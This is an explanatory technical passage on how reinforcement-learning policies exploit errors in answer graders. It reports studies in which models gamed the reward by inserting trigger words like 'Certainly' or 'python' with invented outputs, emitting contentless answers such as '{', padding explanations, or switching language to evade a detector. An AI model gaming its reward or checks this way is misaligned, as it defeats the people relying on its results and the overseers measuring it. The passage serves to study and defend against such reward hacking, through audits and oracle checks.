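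A model's improvement after training is weak evidence that the grader is accurate. A better test is to train a second copy of the original model with a reward that ignores correctness, such as one for putting the answer in a box, and measure how much more the model improves when trained on the grader's verdicts.

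## Grader errors that a model learns to exploit

L and S are averages over the answers that the policy currently writes, so they can change during training if the grader's errors are systematic. Suppose a grader accepts any response containing a certain phrase and is otherwise perfect. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain the phrase, L is 1% and J is 0.99, which would be almost harmless if the errors were random. If the policy learns to use the phrase every time, L rises to 100% and J falls to 0.

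A model can start learning to exploit a grader error from a single group of responses. If it writes eight wrong responses and the grader accepts one because it contains a certain phrase, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. A random lenient error would produce the same advantages once, but a systematic error rewards the same phrase on every question.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

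Egashira and colleagues trained models against deliberately damaged graders and tracked the oracle reward at every update. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, which a program can grade perfectly. They set the difficulty so that both main models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect grader. Each run had 500 updates, and each update used 64 new questions with four responses per question.

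They distinguish three outcomes. In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind that of a run with a perfect grader but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but levels off lower. In a collapse, it eventually falls. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, L = 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
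| Random, S = 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

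The numerical tolerance and "Certainly" errors led to plateaus, and the "python" error led to collapse. The pattern was the same with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

The plateau with the numerical tolerance began early because L reached nearly 100% by about update 50. After that, almost every response earned a reward of 1, so the policy stopped learning. It kept what it had learned, because giving an approximately correct answer does not conflict with giving a correct one.

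For Qwen, the plateau mostly affected how reliably the model solved a question. With 16 attempts per question, the model trained with the "Certainly" error solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% after training with a perfect grader. The difference was larger for OLMo, which solved 82.6% with the error and 96.2% with a perfect grader.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

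Both words guaranteed a reward, but the policies learned to use them differently. With "Certainly", the policy added the word to the start of an ordinary, usually correct solution. With "python", it wrote some code and then made up the output. In one example, it gave −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues describe this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage:

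C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain trigger t

where A* is the advantage that a response would get from a perfect grader. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, so that each correct one has an A* of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the trigger appears in one correct and one wrong response, C is +0.58. If it appears only in two wrong responses, C is −0.58.

To test the idea, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses before this training. The table gives four of the results.

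| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause plateaus even when they were rare, because the policy used them more as it learned to write correct solutions. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common at the start of training. For example, "Reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared as the policy learned to do the arithmetic.

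The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, yet one did no visible harm and the other destroyed the model's ability. L would have been roughly 6% for one grader and 13% for the other if measured before training, and these values would have given little indication that the results would differ so much.

A model also has to produce a trigger during training to learn to exploit it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw triggered by that word did not affect it. With the "Certainly" flaw, it plateaued at a much lower level than the untuned models, probably because it could already write many correct answers without the word.

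The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the grader accepted only 80% of the wrong responses containing "python", training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 updates. When the grader accepted 50%, the policy did not exploit the error. At that rate, a made-up output earns an average reward of 0.5, which is less than the policy earns by doing the arithmetic once it is right more than half the time.

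### A smaller tolerance that did more damage

If the correct answer is 100, a grader with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from 90 to 110. Egashira and colleagues also tried a one-sided grader, which accepts only half of such a range, for example from 100 to 110. It made fewer lenient errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

Accepting errors on only one side of the correct answer may train a policy to overestimate or underestimate, depending on which side is accepted. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the policy's answers are typically off by a few percent in either direction. If the grader accepts small errors on both sides, the policy does best by aiming at 100. If the grader accepts only answers from 100 up to some limit, aiming at 100 gets about half of the policy's answers rejected, while aiming at 105 gets nearly all of them accepted.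 Training therefore teaches the policy to aim too high.

Even a very small tolerance can stop a model from learning. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapsed at every symmetric tolerance tested except one part in 10,000, where it plateaued. The SymPy checker that Xin audited uses that same tolerance. The likely reason is that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so making them exact earned little extra reward.

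### When strict errors do more than delay learning

A policy can often learn to avoid systematic strict errors. If the grader rejects correct answers with displayed formulas but rewards correct answers in other formats, the policy learns to use those other formats, and S falls.

This happened even when the grader rejected every response that a language detector classified as English. S began close to 100%, but both models eventually improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a more ordinary case, in which policies learned to put a box around their answers because Math-Verify would then accept them.

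A strict error does more damage when the policy cannot avoid it. If a grader rejects every answer in one subject, the policy gets no useful feedback there and cannot learn that subject from the rewards. Even when the policy can avoid the error, learning to do so can be slow. When the grader rejected correct answers without a displayed formula, OLMo was still about nine points behind after 500 updates, though longer training might have closed the gap.

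Strict and lenient errors can also interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", OLMo's training collapsed completely. Qwen's training was only delayed, because it answered in Chinese, where the reward for an English word had little effect.

The strict errors of a real checker can also lower the trained model's final accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, with either Math-Verify alone or a hybrid grader. The hybrid sent answers that Math-Verify rejected to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specially trained as a judge. The best version of the trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with the hybrid and 55.0% with Math-Verify alone. More training did not close the gap, and training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer.

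### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the hybrid by training the small judge on graded answers, which produced R1-Distill-Verifier. Among the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the new judge accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% for the original. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%.

The problem was worse in reinforcement learning. After about 450 updates the training reward jumped, while the oracle reward later fell steeply. GPT-4o supplied the oracle reward by grading responses to 1,000 training questions at each saved version of the policy. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Running Math-Verify first did not prevent this, because Math-Verify rejected these responses and passed them to the judge.

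The table compares graders on three training sets. The first two result columns are averages over the six mathematics benchmarks, and the third is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

| Judge used after Math-Verify | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3% | – | – |
| General-Verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

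These are the best scores from each run, so they don't show how far the policy's performance fell afterwards. On general science, even the best version trained with R1-Distill-Verifier scored slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

The policy did not exploit General-Verifier or the original small judge, although both had done badly in static tests with contentless responses. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaw, in which case a stronger policy could still exploit it. In another run with xVerify, which had resisted such responses in static tests, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward and the policy did not collapse.

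### Collapse onto contentless answers

A large general-purpose judge can fail in the same way. A training run with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge led Zhao and colleagues to test contentless responses. During that run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its behaviour moved far from the original model's. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

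In static tests, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset. A policy could therefore earn most of the available reward without solving anything. It is likely to produce the phrase because solutions naturally begin that way. A response that stops there is always wrong, so the phrase is more like the "python" trigger than "Certainly".

Whether a policy finds such a flaw can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten runs on MATH collapsed when trained against the same kind of judge. Most of those five ended up producing empty responses within about 170 updates. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

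The same study retrained the judge to reject the triggers it had found. Across ten runs, the average number of wrong responses accepted during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. A new search still found triggers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so the improvement may not last against a policy that explores more widely.

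### Lenient errors that training did not amplify

The programming tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* were also systematically lenient, since they accepted the same wrong program every time. Yet training against them instead of a stricter set did the model no measurable harm. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B five times with each set of tests, for 400 updates. Any drop in performance on new problems was below 0.75 points, with 95% confidence.

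Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common during training, even when training ran twice as long. There was no sign of an increase in two other small models either. Before training, the models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, so the tests mainly rewarded mistakes the models would have made anyway.

One likely reason is that the mistakes had no common trigger. "Certainly" earns a reward on every sum, but a program that mishandles an empty list passes only if that task's tests omit empty lists. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs confirmed to be wrong were all different. A wrong program also rarely earned more than a right one, because both earned 1 when they passed.

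However, in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the stricter tests, so the update favoured only those programs. This could have made such errors more common, but they did not increase measurably in this experiment. Larger models or longer training could give a different result.

### Audits before training

The same study tested whether developers can find weak tests in advance. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and the audit was based on the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the stricter ones. This share closely predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). On the tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

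An audit of this kind locates the errors but does not show whether training will amplify them. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to predict the damage. Their models explained which of ten features, such as the user's role, had led an access-control system to allow or block an action. A program could work out the deciding features exactly, so it could score every explanation. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with graders that had various faults.

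Before training, the researchers gave each grader pairs of artificial explanations with known true scores. The selection error is the share of pairs in which the grader gives the worse explanation the higher mark, counting ties as half. They also recorded whether the grader's marks were too high or too low on average. The true score was 0.731 before training, and the table shows it after training. Two values come from two runs.

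| Grader | Selection error | Marks on average | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | Correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
| LLM judge | 9.0% | Too low | 0.865 |
| Ignores extra features | 13.2% | Too high | 0.692 |
| Random misreading of features (15%) | 14.3% | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the named features are sufficient | 20.8% | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | Too high | 0.714 |

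With the sufficiency grader, the policies learned to pad their explanations with irrelevant features. If the named features are already enough to settle the decision, adding more cannot make them insufficient, so the grader doesn't penalize padding. In one late example, the policy named eight features when three decided the outcome. In the first run, the grader's average mark rose to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

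With the grader that checked only the decision, 137 of 150 updates had no effect because nearly every response had the right decision. The LLM judge did no measurable harm in its one run. It usually ranked explanations correctly, so its slightly low marks mattered little.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the results with the formula

damage ≈ β × s × u

where damage is the loss in true score compared with exact grading, s is the selection error, and u is the share of updates in which responses to the same question get different marks. Developers can estimate u from a short trial run. The fitted value of β was 1.81 for graders that marked too high and 0.77 for those that marked too low.

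They found smaller values when they repeated the work with different software and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency grader still lowered the true score in all ten new runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the new values of β were less than a third of the old ones. Differences in numerical precision, the number of trained parameters and the amount of training did not explain the discrepancy.

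The replication supports using the audit to identify dangerous graders, but not to predict how much damage they will do. The audit's test cases included padded explanations, which exposed the sufficiency grader's main weakness, but the audit could easily miss an exploit that nobody had thought to include.

### What the training record cannot reveal

During training, a rising reward can mean that the policy is solving more problems or that it is exploiting the grader. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this for a grader that makes no strict errors. Let p be the share of responses that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The policy's accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 70% while q rises from 20% to 60%, the reward goes up but accuracy falls from 40% to 28%.

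They prove that, under idealised continuous training, q grows when

(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|² > 0

Here g, h and n are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. Each points in the direction that most increases the probability of that kind of response. The first term is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. The second term is never negative and increases with q if the gradients stay the same, so an increase in wrongly accepted responses can lead to further increases.

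In one of their simulations, accuracy fell throughout when half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it kept rising until the simulation ended. The starting frequency of the error mattered here, as it did for the phrases that triggered rewards in arithmetic.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone is not, in general, enough to identify wrongly accepted answers. Suppose a grader accepts both 12 and 15 as answers to a question with only one correct answer. Whichever is correct, the grader gives the same verdicts and the policy receives the same updates, so every response, reward, probability and gradient in the record has the same distribution. A monitoring program that reads only the record therefore cannot determine which answer is wrong.

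It is also not guaranteed to fix the problem. Making 12 less likely would reduce errors if 15 were correct, but would reduce correct answers if 12 were. Penalties that keep the policy close to the original model have the same limitation, because they do not use information about which accepted answers are correct.

Monitoring is still useful despite the proof, because developers usually know things that the verdicts don't contain. For example, a developer who reads the response "{" can see that it does not solve a mathematics problem. A sudden fall in response length, as in Zhao and colleagues' run, is a good reason to read some of the responses. But the fall alone does not prove that they are wrong, since a policy might also learn to give correct answers more briefly.

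### Correcting training with audited responses

Moya and colleagues propose checking some accepted responses for correctness and using the results to change the updates. If r is the gradient that increases the reward and a is the gradient of the probability of the wrong responses found in the audit, the corrected direction is

r − λP(a)

where λ sets the strength of the correction and P removes the part of a that is parallel to r. The correction is therefore at right angles to r and doesn't change how fast the total acceptance rate rises. Accepted responses are either correct or wrong, so whatever probability the correction takes from the wrong ones goes to the correct ones.

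The guarantee requires a strong enough correction, no strict errors, and audits that cover every wrongly accepted response the policy produces. It also assumes exact gradients and very small updates, whereas real training uses estimated gradients and larger updates.

They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned a reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the grader accepted and 40% wrong responses that it rejected.

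| Training | Correct responses on new prompts |
|---|---|
| No audits | 2.2% |
| A quarter of accepted responses audited | 95.2% |
| All accepted responses audited | 97.2% |

Without audits, the grader accepted 99.4% of the responses. Auditing only a quarter of accepted responses probably worked well because the errors were similar, so correcting one case of hint copying also discouraged copying on other prompts. It might work less well against varied mistakes, such as those in the programming study. Auditing that many responses could also be expensive in ordinary training.

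Far fewer checks are enough to detect a problem. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong response. Developers need to repeat the check during training, because exploitation can start late. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the training and oracle rewards diverged after about 200 updates on general science, but only after about 450 on DeepScaleR.

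### Occasional oracle rewards

Developers can also use an accurate but expensive grader for some of the updates. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a damaged grader and a perfect one. For the errors that had caused plateaus, using the perfect grader once every ten updates let the model reach most of the lost performance, but later. For the "python" error, training still collapsed with this schedule, though slightly more slowly. Using the perfect grader every second update prevented the collapse.

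In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, and the damaged grader's L still rose to 100%. That grader then gave every response the same reward, so its updates had no effect and the policy learned only from the perfect grader. This explains why one accurate update in ten can be enough after a plateau, although learning is slow. With "python", the damaged grader's updates trained the policy to make up answers, and one accurate update in ten was not enough to undo them.
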